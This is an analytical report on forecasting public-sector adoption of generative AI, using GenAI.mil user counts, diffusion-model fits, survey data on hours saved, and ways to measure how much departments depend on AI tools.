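The first calculation assumes that all 3 million staff will eventually log in. On day 55 there were 1.1 million users and 1.9 million non-users, a ratio of 0.58. By day 205 the ratio was 1.7 to 1.3, or 1.31. It had grown 2.26-fold in 150 days, so r is 0.0054 a day. At that rate, the ratio would grow another 1.56-fold over the next 82 days, to 2.04, which corresponds to 2.01 million users.

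If only 1.8 million people will ever have a reason to open the site, the ratio rises from 1.57 to 17 over the same 150 days, so r is 0.0159. By day 287 the ratio is 62, which means 1.77 million users.

| Assumed ceiling K | r per day | Midpoint t0 | 23 April 2026 (official count 1.2 million) | 22 September 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 0.0159 | day 27 | 1.53 million | 1.77 million | 1.80 million |
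| 2.2 million | 0.0082 | day 55 | 1.45 million | 1.91 million | 2.19 million |
| 3.0 million | 0.0054 | day 156 | 1.42 million | 2.01 million | 2.89 million |
| 3.5 million | 0.0048 | day 217 | 1.41 million | 2.04 million | 3.25 million |

All four curves pass through the same two counts, so those counts cannot help anyone choose between the curves. They are still within 270,000 of each other in September 2026, but almost 1.5 million apart by the end of 2027.

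Officials gave two figures in the week of the target date. In Harper, James Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform, which is close to the forecast with a ceiling of 1.8 million. Two days later Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week, which is close to the forecast with a ceiling of 3 million. Forecasters who disagreed about the ceiling could therefore both claim to be right. Neither forecast can be scored, because neither specified who would count "users", over what period or by what date.

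Rounding adds a little uncertainty. If "almost 1.7 million" meant 1.65 million, the forecast with the 3 million ceiling falls to 1.94 million.

The April count is a more serious problem, because all four curves are 200,000 to 330,000 too high for 23 April, when DefenseScoop reported more than 1.2 million users. The total had grown by about 9% in the previous 80 days, and it then grew by 42% in the next 70. Percentage growth on a logistic curve can only slow down, so no logistic curve can pass through all three counts, whatever its ceiling. The curves also imply that about 700,000 to 900,000 people were already users on launch day, because a logistic curve never starts from zero.

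### Why early data barely fix the ceiling

More counts would help less than one might expect. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examines the effects of estimating the ceiling from the data. The usual method, nonlinear least squares, tries many combinations of K, p and q and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between curve and data. In the early part of an S-curve, a low ceiling with strong imitation looks almost the same as a high ceiling with weak imitation, so small errors in the counts determine which combination fits best.

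The errors are systematic, and the fitted ceiling tends to settle close to the last observed count. In simulations resembling typical marketing data, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. If GenAI.mil's true ceiling were 3 million, a 20% underestimate would put it at 2.4 million, and the platform would appear to be spreading fast and already close to its ceiling.

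The estimates also shift as new data arrive. Across twelve innovations, when the number of observed adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimate of imitation fell by about 10%. A forecaster who refits every quarter and sees the ceiling rise should suspect this bias before concluding that demand has grown. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later study, found that the estimates can drift the other way when the curve is lopsided, so adding 20% to every fitted ceiling would not fix the problem.

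*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 112,086 home solar installations and estimated a ceiling of 118,600, only 6% higher. It concluded that growth was close to saturation. That may be true, but the bias toward low ceilings would produce the same result in a market with years of growth left. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to another home solar market at an early stage. The Bass model's predictions for later quarters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households decide.

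Better methods exist. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens, including Bayesian estimation, which starts with an estimate based on similar products and updates it as data arrive. It also cites research in which a search method modelled on natural selection gave unbiased estimates from sales data that stopped before the peak. But these methods need a reasonably long and consistent series, and the Pentagon has published only about a dozen rounded totals. With so few, forecasters have to set the ceiling using outside information, such as the number of staff who do desk work.

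Even a well-chosen ceiling can change. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve sets the ceiling too low for a general technology, because each new capability creates new uses. It stacks three curves instead, for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous systems. The argument is sound, but nobody can observe the start dates and heights of the extra curves in advance, so a forecaster gains flexibility without much accuracy. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the Bass model, the estimates drifted more.

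Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, which may have moved the platform's ceiling. Mazol said the department will also put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. That may move the ceiling again, because staff who work mainly on those networks had little reason to open an unclassified chatbot. The simplest way to handle such events is to write one forecast for each plausible ceiling and attach a probability to each.

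### An order is not imitation

In the Bass model, the share of people not yet using the tool who join each day must rise as the number of users grows. GenAI.mil's counts allow a direct check of this, again assuming a ceiling of 3 million users.

| Period | Users at start and end | Share of remaining non-users who joined, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December to 2 February | 0 to 1.1 million | 0.83% |
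| 2 February to 1 May | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 0.13% |
| 1 May to 2 July | 1.3 to 1.7 million | 0.43% |

The share was highest at the start, when there were no colleagues to imitate, and then fell by more than four fifths. Fitting the Bass model to the day 55 and day 205 counts gives a negative coefficient of imitation for any ceiling above about 1.75 million. Taken literally, that would mean staff became less likely to try the platform as more of their colleagues used it.

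The simpler explanation is that Pete Hegseth told everyone to log in. People who would have waited to hear from a colleague joined in the first weeks, and the rest were harder to reach. In January, the Marine Corps named GenAI.mil its preferred platform in a force-wide message, so thousands of people got the same instruction on the same day. Bass assumed that one person's adoption makes the next person's more likely. Under an order, both adopt because someone else told them to, and the curve reflects how fast instructions travel down the chain of command.

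A default installation also breaks the assumption. When a chatbot is added to office software that a department already has, access jumps from zero to the ceiling overnight, so there is no curve to fit. First use may still spread by example, but a count that includes accidental clicks will hide that spread.

Private use also weakens the link. Someone who learned to use ChatGPT at home may start using it at work on the first day the department allows it, even if few of her colleagues do. She imitates friends and family, whom N/K does not count.

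Forecasters could model an order to log in the way *The Bass Model*, a teaching text on marketing, models advertising. It multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor x(t), which is 1 at the normal level of marketing and 2 when, say, advertising doubles. GenAI.mil's joining rate in the first eight weeks was more than six times the rate in the next three months, so x would have been at least six if the later period was normal. But that factor was measured after the order, and the next order, to a different workforce, may have a different effect. A forecaster does better to leave the weeks after an order out of the fit and start from the first quiet period.

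### Why curves of ever-users flatten

The number of people who have ever used the tool has to level off, because each person is counted only once and fewer people remain who haven't tried it. A flattening curve therefore doesn't show that interest is fading.

Staff turnover keeps the cumulative user count from going completely flat. If a tenth of the Pentagon's 3 million staff are replaced every year and every newcomer logs in, the count still grows by 300,000 a year after all existing staff have tried GenAI.mil, because it includes people who have left. Two years later it would be 3.6 million, or 120% of the workforce.

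The number of active users can follow a quite different path from the number of ever-users, because people stop. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model that subtracts a term μN, where μ is the share of current users who give up in each period. Suppose one in ten active users in the invented department stops each week and can rejoin later like anyone else, with the same p and q as before. The number of active users then settles at about 2,200, or 27% of the 8,000, while the number of ever-users climbs towards 8,000. A forecaster who looked only at ever-users would expect nearly four times as many active users as the department would ever have.

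*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) follows a document-analysis tool over 18 months among 1,200 office workers at a large American firm. Weekly active users fell and later recovered, as the firm moved the tool from a separate chat window into its normal work systems and then gave it tasks to carry out by itself. Plain logistic and Bass curves cannot produce such a dip, and their average errors were more than four times those of a model with separate parts for lasting use and early novelty. That model had more freedom to fit, and the comparison covers only past data. Still, the dip shows that a first-year decline can precede growth, so an S-curve fitted to a government's first year of weekly use could give a forecast that is too high or too low.

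### Choosing the reference class

Early counts are little help in estimating the ceiling or later pace of adoption, so much of a forecast depends on past cases. The histories of email, mobile devices and cloud computing suggest five features to compare.

| | Unit counted | Cost of adding one more | Approval | Mandate | Earlier private use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | accounts | close to nothing once an office had a network | seldom a purchase of its own | every workstation by the end of 1996, when use was already rising | little |
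| Mobile devices | handsets | about $800 a year | security clearance for each type of phone | none, and a 2011 order to cut devices that staff did not need | widespread by 2012 |
| Cloud computing | systems or spending | a project with its own budget | security review of each service | Cloud First, from December 2010 | irrelevant |
| AI chatbots | people who have used them | nothing per user under deals of $1 or less per agency, $191 a year before | one decision for a whole platform | an order to log in at the Pentagon, elsewhere mostly encouragement | widespread |
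| AI built into a service | procedures | a project with its own budget | review of each system, stricter for decisions about people | rare | irrelevant |

Chatbots are like email in their cost and like mobile phones in their private use, and they needed fewer approvals than either. AI inside a benefits system or a tax office resembles cloud computing in almost every feature. A single curve for "AI in government" would average two adoption processes, one of which may take a decade longer than the other.

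There is a good case that AI will spread faster than any of the three older technologies. Email had to wait for desktop computers and networks, and phones had to be bought one by one, but a chatbot runs on equipment workers already have. In the surveys by Esnaashari and colleagues, the share of British public sector workers who had used generative AI rose from 22% to 55% between 2023 and March 2025. If the two surveys were about 16 months apart and every worker is a possible user, r is about 1.1 a year, and the rise from 10% to 90% would take four years, compared with 14 for email. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites research at an American university that found AI adoption outpaced classical diffusion benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. GenAI.mil is faster still, with an r of nearly 2 a year at a ceiling of 3 million.

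People also seem to keep using the tools. Between 65% and 80% of generative AI users in the multi-country survey said they used it daily or weekly. Of those who had ever used any kind of AI at work, 15% had stopped. The panel's members are probably keener on technology than their colleagues, but even after a large adjustment for that, chatbots would keep an unusually high share of their users for office software.

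Others accept all of this but argue that only first use is fast. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 36% of British respondents, 32% of Americans and 19% of those in the EU worked for organisations that had adopted AI, far below the shares who used it themselves. Although 79% of users thought AI had made them more productive, only 29% said their employers now expected more of them. Organisations that had rebuilt their work around the tools would presumably have raised their expectations. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), individual doctors adopted note-drafting software within months, but hospitals needed 18 to 24 months to reorganise their record-keeping around it.

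The idea has a longer history in research on business software. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer (1999) compared when firms acquired three programming technologies with when they deployed them, plotting a curve for each. Deployment lagged far behind acquisition for CASE, a family of tools that automated parts of software design. The gap was smaller but still significant for relational databases and a group of high-level programming languages. They called the impression from the acquisition curve illusory, because anyone who fitted a model to purchases would have judged CASE a success that was bound to become universal.

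They expected wide assimilation gaps where a technology becomes more valuable as others adopt it, which encourages firms to buy early, and where it is hard to learn, which slows them afterwards. A chatbot is easy to learn for drafting an email, so the gap for that use may be short. Prices of $1 an agency encourage early acquisition even more strongly than the hope that others would adopt did. Redesigning an office's procedures is hard to learn, so the comparison with CASE would be strongest there.

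GenAI.mil gave 3 million people at the Pentagon access on day 0, and half of them had used it by about 12 June 2026, roughly six months later. Near-daily use had still not reached half the workforce in September, when Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users amounted to 17%. With email, about four years passed between half of federal staff having accounts and half using them daily.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separate when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used, for 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. When they plotted, for example, telephone lines relative to national income, the curves for different countries had much the same shape, but some sat further right or lower down. They interpreted the rightward shift as the adoption lag, the time a technology took to arrive, and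 the downward shift as less intensive use. The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones.

Over the two centuries, the lags converged, so that new technologies reached poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Their model attributes the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century to intensity. The numbers do not carry over to government departments adopting AI over a few years, but the method of measuring lag and intensity separately does. Two ministries could reach 60% first use in the same month and end up far apart in how much work they do with the tools, and a forecast of first use would not show the difference.

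It is therefore reasonable to forecast first use from AI's own short record, regular use from email with a shorter lag, and the rebuilding of services from the cloud. Forecasters who take growth rates from elsewhere should likewise check what those rates measure. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) obtains an r of 0.25 from nine annual surveys of AI adoption by businesses, close to the 0.27 implied by the estimate for mobile devices, and 0.13 from the share of job advertisements related to AI. It then uses 0.85 for AI agents. Going from 10% to 90% would take about 18 years at 0.25, 34 years at 0.13 and 5 years at 0.85.

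### Predictions that can already be checked

*Toward a new AI winter?* notes that formal models of AI's spread are scarce in every sector. For governments, most of the predictions that can be checked are plans to give staff access to AI tools. HMRC came within 10% of its first target for Copilot licences, and its second target is due at the end of 2026. Japan's Digital Agency planned to give 180,000 staff access to GENAI and did so within months.

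These plans fared well because the organisations making them controlled the outcome. A department can buy licences on schedule, but it can't control how soon its staff make a habit of using them. The forecasts of federal cloud spending from 2011 are a better guide to how predictions of use turn out. INPUT's forecast, which started from current spending, came far closer than the $20 billion that readers took from the government's strategy.

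### A sample forecast for the end of 2027

The example below uses GenAI.mil because it has the longest public series. The probabilities only illustrate how to write such a forecast, and anyone with access to the logs should replace them.

**Question.** How many different people will submit at least one prompt to a generative AI model on GenAI.mil in an average week at the end of 2027?

**Threshold.** 1.5 million people.

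The answer is the average of the three weekly counts from Monday 29 November to Sunday 19 December 2027, a window that avoids both Thanksgiving and Christmas.

The base is fixed now at 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors, so the threshold stays at 1.5 million even if the department later changes its estimate of the workforce.

The data source is a count from the platform's logs that the Pentagon publishes, gives to Congress or supplies to the GAO by 30 June 2028. The count must state which weeks it covers, include each person only once regardless of how many models they use, and exclude people who only searched for documents. Without such a count, the question is void.

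The estimate has two parts, the number of ever-users by then and the share of them who return in a given week. The ceilings in the worked fit give roughly 1.8, 2.2 and 2.9 million ever-users. For the share who return, the logs of Japan's Digital Agency gave 31% to 41%, and the multi-country survey's 65% to 80% is a generous upper guide. Multiplying the two gives these weekly totals:

| Ever-users at the end of 2027 | 35% return each week | 50% return | 65% return |
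|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 0.63 million | 0.90 million | 1.17 million |
| 2.2 million | 0.77 million | 1.10 million | 1.43 million |
| 2.9 million | 1.02 million | 1.45 million | 1.89 million |

The table has nine cells, but they are not equally likely, and only one of them exceeds the threshold. Three scenarios follow.

| Scenario | Weekly users | Probability (illustrative) | What it would look like |
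|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | under 1 million | 35% | Most staff have tried the platform, and a minority of desk workers use it regularly. |
| Steady spread | 1 million to 1.5 million | 40% | Better models and training bring back many who tried it once. |
| Majority use | 1.5 million or more | 25% | Half the workforce uses it every week, probably because everyday systems now run through it. |

The table of cells alone would give majority use a probability below 25%. The forecast probability is higher because the models are improving, the classified networks will bring in new users, and the headline figure of 2 million in one week has a small chance of being correct. If it is, the platform passed the threshold in September 2026.

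Certain news should change the numbers by amounts that the forecaster writes down beforehand.

| News before December 2027 | Probability of majority use (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| A dated weekly count from the logs shows more than 1 million users by mid-2027 | 45% |
| A dated weekly count shows fewer than 600,000 | 10% |
| The department rations use because it lacks computing power | 15% |
| A compulsory task, such as filing travel claims, moves to a chatbot on the platform | 60% |

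Rationing is a real possibility, since Cameron Stanley told the conference that the department would have to choose models of the right size to reduce running costs. The last item would raise the count but make it a poorer measure of voluntary use, so a forecaster would do well to start a new series from that date.

Once the count is available, anyone can score the forecast. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, with 1 for the scenario that occurred and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The forecast above would score 0.55 if steady spread occurred, 0.65 for a plateau and 0.85 for majority use. A forecaster with no information who gave each scenario a probability of one third would score 0.67 whichever occurred. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it helps to ask the same question about several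 departments.

The most likely outcome may be that the question is void, because in ten months of announcements officials gave only one weekly figure and did not define it. A backup question can use a number that officials do publish: will an official state by 31 December 2027 that at least 2.5 million people have used GenAI.mil? An illustrative probability is 55%. This question can be scored from a press release, but it tests only how many people have used the platform.

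Evidence from outside the department could be used to check whichever figure it publishes. Atkinson and O'Bryan found statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing in four of their ten series of government documents by 2026. If official weekly counts doubled by the end of 2027 but the share of AI-written text in comparable documents did not change, the forecaster would have reason to ask what the new users were doing. They might be summarising papers or writing code, which leave no trace in published prose, or opening the site without using it.

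## The data needed to forecast dependence

Even an accurate forecast of weekly users would not show how much work would stop if the tool disappeared. A short formula expresses that amount for any service:

B = (O − U) × T

O is the service's normal weekly output with the tool. U is what the same staff could produce in a week without it, and T is the number of weeks they would need to get a replacement working. B is the backlog at the end of that time. If staff could produce just as much without the tool, B is zero, no matter how many of them use it.

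### Two departments

In a hypothetical policy department with 10,000 staff, 8,000 use a chatbot at least once a month, mostly to tidy emails and shorten reports. Each saves half an hour a week, for a total of 4,000 hours, or 1% of the department's working time. The department has cut no posts and changed no procedures. If the tool were withdrawn, staff would polish fewer emails and finish some work late.

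A benefits department of the same size has only 1,000 AI users, all of them caseworkers. The tool summarises the evidence in each claim and drafts a decision for the caseworker to check. Before the department introduced it, 1,500 caseworkers decided 20 claims a week each. Now 1,000 decide 30 each, so the total is still 30,000, and the department has moved the other 500 posts elsewhere. Of the current caseworkers, 400 joined after the tool was in use and never learned to work through a file from scratch. Without the tool, those 400 would each decide 10 claims a week, while their experienced colleagues would go back to 20.

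Without the tool, the department would therefore decide 600 × 20 + 400 × 10, or 16,000 claims a week, which is 14,000 fewer than with it. If the department needed eight weeks to get another supplier's tool working, the backlog would reach 112,000 claims. Even if the restored service could decide 5% more claims than came in, clearing the backlog would take almost a year and a half.

| | Policy department | Benefits department |
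|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 80% of staff | 10% of staff |
| Working hours spent with the tool | 2% | 4% |
| Posts given up | none | 500 |
| Lost each week without the tool | about 1% of staff time | 14,000 claims, or 47% of output |
| Backlog after eight weeks | close to none | 112,000 claims |

Dependence can also grow while the number of users stays the same. Suppose 200 experienced caseworkers leave over the next year and newcomers who have only worked with the tool replace them. Unaided output falls to 14,000 claims a week and the weekly loss rises to 16,000. The department still has 1,000 users, so a diffusion curve would stay flat.

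### Seven measures, and who holds them

Many departments already publish O, such as the number of claims decided or letters answered, for their main services. Hardly any know U or T, so a forecaster has to estimate them from other measures.

| Measure | Who holds the data | Published? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use per person, and their distribution | the department, in the supplier's logs | seldom | one click makes a day of use |
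| Share of working hours | nobody, until the department surveys its staff | mostly in national surveys | people misjudge their own time |
| Share of outputs with an AI step | the owner of the case system, if it records the step | almost never | a spelling check counts the same as a drafted decision |
| Agents that run regularly | the platform's operator | only the number built | an agent can run every night with nobody reading the result |
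| Staff who can still do the task unaided | nobody, until managers test it | no | people do well on easy cases |
| Time to switch supplier | the IT and procurement teams | no | a written plan may never have had a rehearsal |
| Spending | the finance team and the supplier | some contract totals | a discount looks like falling use |

Days of use should come from logs rather than from memory. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) compared how often product managers said they used AI with the number of queries they had sent. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Self-reports can show roughly how many people use a tool often, but they are a weak guide to who those people are.

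Logs in turn are bad at showing what the work was for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared its own survey of American workers with studies that sorted chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot into job tasks. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written material, though only 2.4% of workers have jobs that list this as a task. Software that sorts chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it labels both a caseworker correcting a decision letter and a press officer correcting a speech as "editing".

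A department that wants to know what share of its outputs involve an AI step therefore needs its case system to record that step. One extra field would be enough to show whether the tool drafted the decision and whether the caseworker accepted, changed or discarded the draft. An acceptance rate near 100% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them, which is a problem even without an outage.

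The Pentagon has given the largest and least consistent public figures for agents. Its figure fell from 100,000 in April 2026 to 60,000 in May, but in June CDAO (2026) wrote that GenAI.mil users had deployed "hundreds of thousands". That means at least 200,000, or one for every eight people who had ever used the platform. If all three figures counted the same thing, the total more than tripled between May and June. More likely, the officials counted different things, such as shared agents in one case and every saved set of instructions in another.

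Counting an agent that someone built in ten minutes and forgot doesn't help forecast dependence. A better count would include only agents that ran in each of the past four weeks and whose results someone other than the builder used. The second condition excludes much private tinkering, but also a few agents on which one specialist relies. As Harper reported, Cameron Stanley said at the September conference that the department was looking at how it integrates agents and maps the workflows around them. Such a map would be more useful than any total because it would show which procedures would break without the agents. The US health department, HHS, also wants to learn how its more advanced users work. *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the agency wants to know what it would take to deploy tools that go beyond chatbots to all its staff.

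A benefits department could measure U by picking 50 caseworkers at random each quarter to work for a day without the tool on an ordinary mix of claims, much as hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their record systems fail. The caseworkers' output, after a later check for errors, would be a direct estimate of what the department could still do without the tool. The estimate would be a little too high, because people can put off hard files for a day but not for two months. The share of caseworkers hired since the tool arrived is an easier substitute to collect, because the payroll office already has it.

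T depends on what staff use the tool for. Someone drafting an email on GenAI.mil can move from Gemini to ChatGPT in seconds. An agency whose procedures run on one model has to retest its instructions, reconnect the case files and satisfy the security reviewers before it can switch. As with the cloud, it still has to do this work even if it already has contracts with two suppliers.

### What hours-based surveys show

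Labour economists have gone further than governments in measuring how intensively people use AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming add questions about it to the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Its wording matches the US government's employment survey where possible. They recruit respondents from an online panel and weight the answers to match the population.

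*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, measures assisted hours by multiplying the number of days a person used generative AI in the previous week by the time they spent on it per day. Respondents choose the daily time from ranges such as "1 to 4 hours", which give a lower and an upper bound, and the series reports the midpoint. Someone who used AI on three days, for one to four hours each day, has between 3 and 12 assisted hours and is counted as having 7.5. If most such people spend little more than an hour a day, the published figure is too high. For a forecast, the level matters less than the trend, which this problem affects only if people's daily use shifts within a range.

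FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the latest figures.

| Share, all employed adults | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by it | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Hours per user only weakly support the blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on the tools more heavily. Assisted hours rose from about 14.5% of a user's working time to 16%, and saved hours stayed at just under 6%. The starting points are approximate because the data on hours begin a quarter later than the data on users. Most of the growth in hours came from new users. A forecast of national hours that multiplied the rise in users by a steep rise in hours per user would have been much too high so far.

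The survey question on time saved comes close to measuring dependence. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming describe asking people who used AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to complete the same work without it. If the answers are taken literally, withdrawing AI nationwide would add 2.2% to working time, or 53 minutes to a 40-hour week. But the question assumes that everyone could do the same work without AI given enough time, whereas a newcomer in the benefits department could not and may not realize it.

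Time savings also vary widely. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimated that people who had used generative AI in the previous week reduced their working time by 3.8% on average. About half of them saved almost nothing, but a small group reported savings of more than 20%, and dependence would start in that group.

The US Census Bureau asked similar questions in March 2026 and found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). Of those, 24% had used it every day in the past week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. So about 38% of all workers had used it that week, including 13% who used it every day. The 38% is almost the same as in the Real-Time Population Survey, but this is partly luck, because the bureau's definition of AI is broader and includes voice recognition. A forecaster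 who took the 55% as a measure of regular use would overstate regular use by nearly half.

Among Census survey respondents who had used AI in the previous week, 25% thought it had saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% thought they had saved no time, and 3% thought they had lost time. Using the middle of each range, and counting the top answer as four hours, gives an average of about 1.7 hours. The 30% who reported saving three hours or more account for two thirds of the total time saved.

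Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* averages the tracker's industry figures over three quarters and finds savings of around 1% of hours in public administration, against 3% to 4% in information, finance and professional services. That is about 24 minutes per public employee per week, the same as in the invented policy department. The samples are small, and one industry fell from 2.3% to 0.7% within a year from chance alone, so the ranking of industries is more reliable than any change in one of them. The *Real-Time Population Survey* page on ALFRED, the St. Louis bank's archive, also lists a quarterly adoption rate for public administration, which a forecaster could compare with a single agency's rate. An earlier survey by Oliver Giesecke of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that one in four public employees used generative AI for work and one in six used it at least weekly.

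Survey results depend heavily on how the question is framed. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,010 workers in September 2025 for *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*. In that survey, 21% said at least some of their work was done with AI, and 65% said they used it little or not at all. Two months later, the Real-Time Population Survey put work-related use at about 41%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Roughly half the people who use AI for work may therefore not think of it as doing any real part of their job. Allen also gives the Census Bureau's figure of about 18% at the end of 2025, which counts firms rather than people.

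The task-level results suggest that few workplaces resemble the benefits department. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), a summary by the same research team, reports that most of the people who perform a task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of job tasks, and that no task passed 70%. Bick and his co-workers call this adoption widespread but shallow. Some of the lowest rates are in clerical jobs that are common in government. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with a predicted 61%, and privacy rules on sensitive records are a likely reason. However, national averages combine thousands of employers, so one agency could run every claim through a model without noticeably changing the figures.

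An agency could easily copy the survey's method. Each worker sees the ten most important tasks in their occupation, selects the ones they perform, and then selects which of those they regularly use AI for. A department would learn which tasks 60% or 90% of its staff use AI for, and could start with those tasks when testing what staff produce without AI.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, surveyed 412 people about how many hours they saved with AI and how many colleagues the work would otherwise have involved. The second question is useful for forecasting dependence. An official who used to ask a statistician and now asks a chatbot might report saving 20 minutes, but if the department has since lost the statistician, that figure badly understates what it would lose without the chatbot.

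### Outages and withdrawn tools

Survey respondents have to imagine working without the tool. Sometimes people do lose access to it, and a forecaster can then look at what happened to their output.

Outages are the shortest tests of dependence. Suppose a unit of the invented department normally answers 750 letters in an afternoon. During a four-hour outage it answers 500, and the next day it answers 150 more than usual. The unit has lost 100 letters of output for good, and the 150 answered late show that staff put off work they expected the tool to help with. Comparing the unit with a similar one that doesn't use the tool, on the same afternoon, would remove the effect of an unusually quiet day. Suppliers generally post the times of their outages, so the missing data are the departments' own hourly counts. An outage of a few hours is weak evidence of what would happen if staff lost the tool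 for eight weeks and couldn't wait for it to return.

Withdrawals last longer, and American agencies went through several in 2026. Most arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 8 June, more than three months after it threatened to blacklist the company, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems. Security approvals on secret networks probably explain much of that delay, so it would be wrong to assume three months for an ordinary chatbot, but this is one of the few real observations of T for classified work.

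The next loss was more sudden. On 13 June, Anthropic said it would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers because the government had imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Ten days later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta (2026)) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had lost access to Mythos 5. The government later lifted the restrictions, ending what CBS News described as a weekslong dispute (*Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

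A federal judge ruled against the supply-chain designation in late August, calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless," according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the designation still stood (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026)). In these cases the government's own decisions cut off the tool, whereas planners usually think of a supplier going bankrupt or raising its prices. An agency had little say in how long the loss would last.

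No agency seems to have published what its staff did in those weeks. They may have used an older model, moved to another supplier, gone back to earlier methods, opened private accounts or left some work undone. Agencies could look for a jump in the use of other approved tools, visits to public chatbots in network logs, and a drop in finished work. An agency that lost only its best model learned how much it depended on that model, which is a much weaker test than losing AI altogether. The best public evidence of how people cope with losing AI is still the 13 interviews that Britain's Department for Business and Trade held after it took back its Copilot licences.

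The Pentagon created a less dramatic test of dependence when it moved its GAMECHANGER search tool to GenAI.mil on 26 June. The old application held more than 50,000 documents and, according to CDAO, often cut research "from months down to hours". After the move, users had only a beta version, with the full service due later in the summer. If savings that large were typical, policy offices should have received many more questions in July, or staff should have taken noticeably longer to finish their research. Anyone at the department with a count of those questions could check whether they rose.

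### The end of the $1 offer

A price change is a milder test, since staff keep the tool but somebody has to decide whether each use is worth paying for. OpenAI's $1 deal with GSA ran out on 30 September 2026. Its successor lasts until the end of 2028 and charges for tokens at half the normal price. Will reported that the new deal has no platform fee or minimum spend, and that OpenAI is also waiving its monthly licence fee of $15 per user. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) described the change as a move from a flat fee to a usage-based approach. Anthropic made the same switch at the end of October, with 40% off, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

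Counts of people with access will be as uninformative as before because an extra account still costs an agency nothing. An extra request now costs money, so if an office's use is the same in December as in September, its managers think the work is worth the bill. If use falls by 80%, most of the September use was optional.

Several things could distort the comparison. The new price began on the first day of the federal financial year, when budgets and projects change anyway. Other chatbots also stayed almost free for a while. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives 31 October as the end of the $1 offer for Claude, and Google's price of 47 cents per agency for Gemini ran until 15 November. An office that cut its ChatGPT use in October may have moved to Gemini. A fair comparison would therefore include use of every tool and start in the second half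 of November, or later if Google extended its offer again. Managers also see the bill while staff don't, so a cap on spending shows what managers value and can afford, which may differ from what caseworkers need.

Billing data could nonetheless be the federal government's best new source on how intensively its agencies use generative AI. An agency that pays by the token has to know which offices run up the cost, whereas under a flat fee it could ignore this. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a few power users can account for a disproportionate share of the spending. A forecaster would want usage broken down by office and month, with automated use separate from people typing. Steady volume every working day from one benefits office would strongly suggest that its casework runs through the tool.

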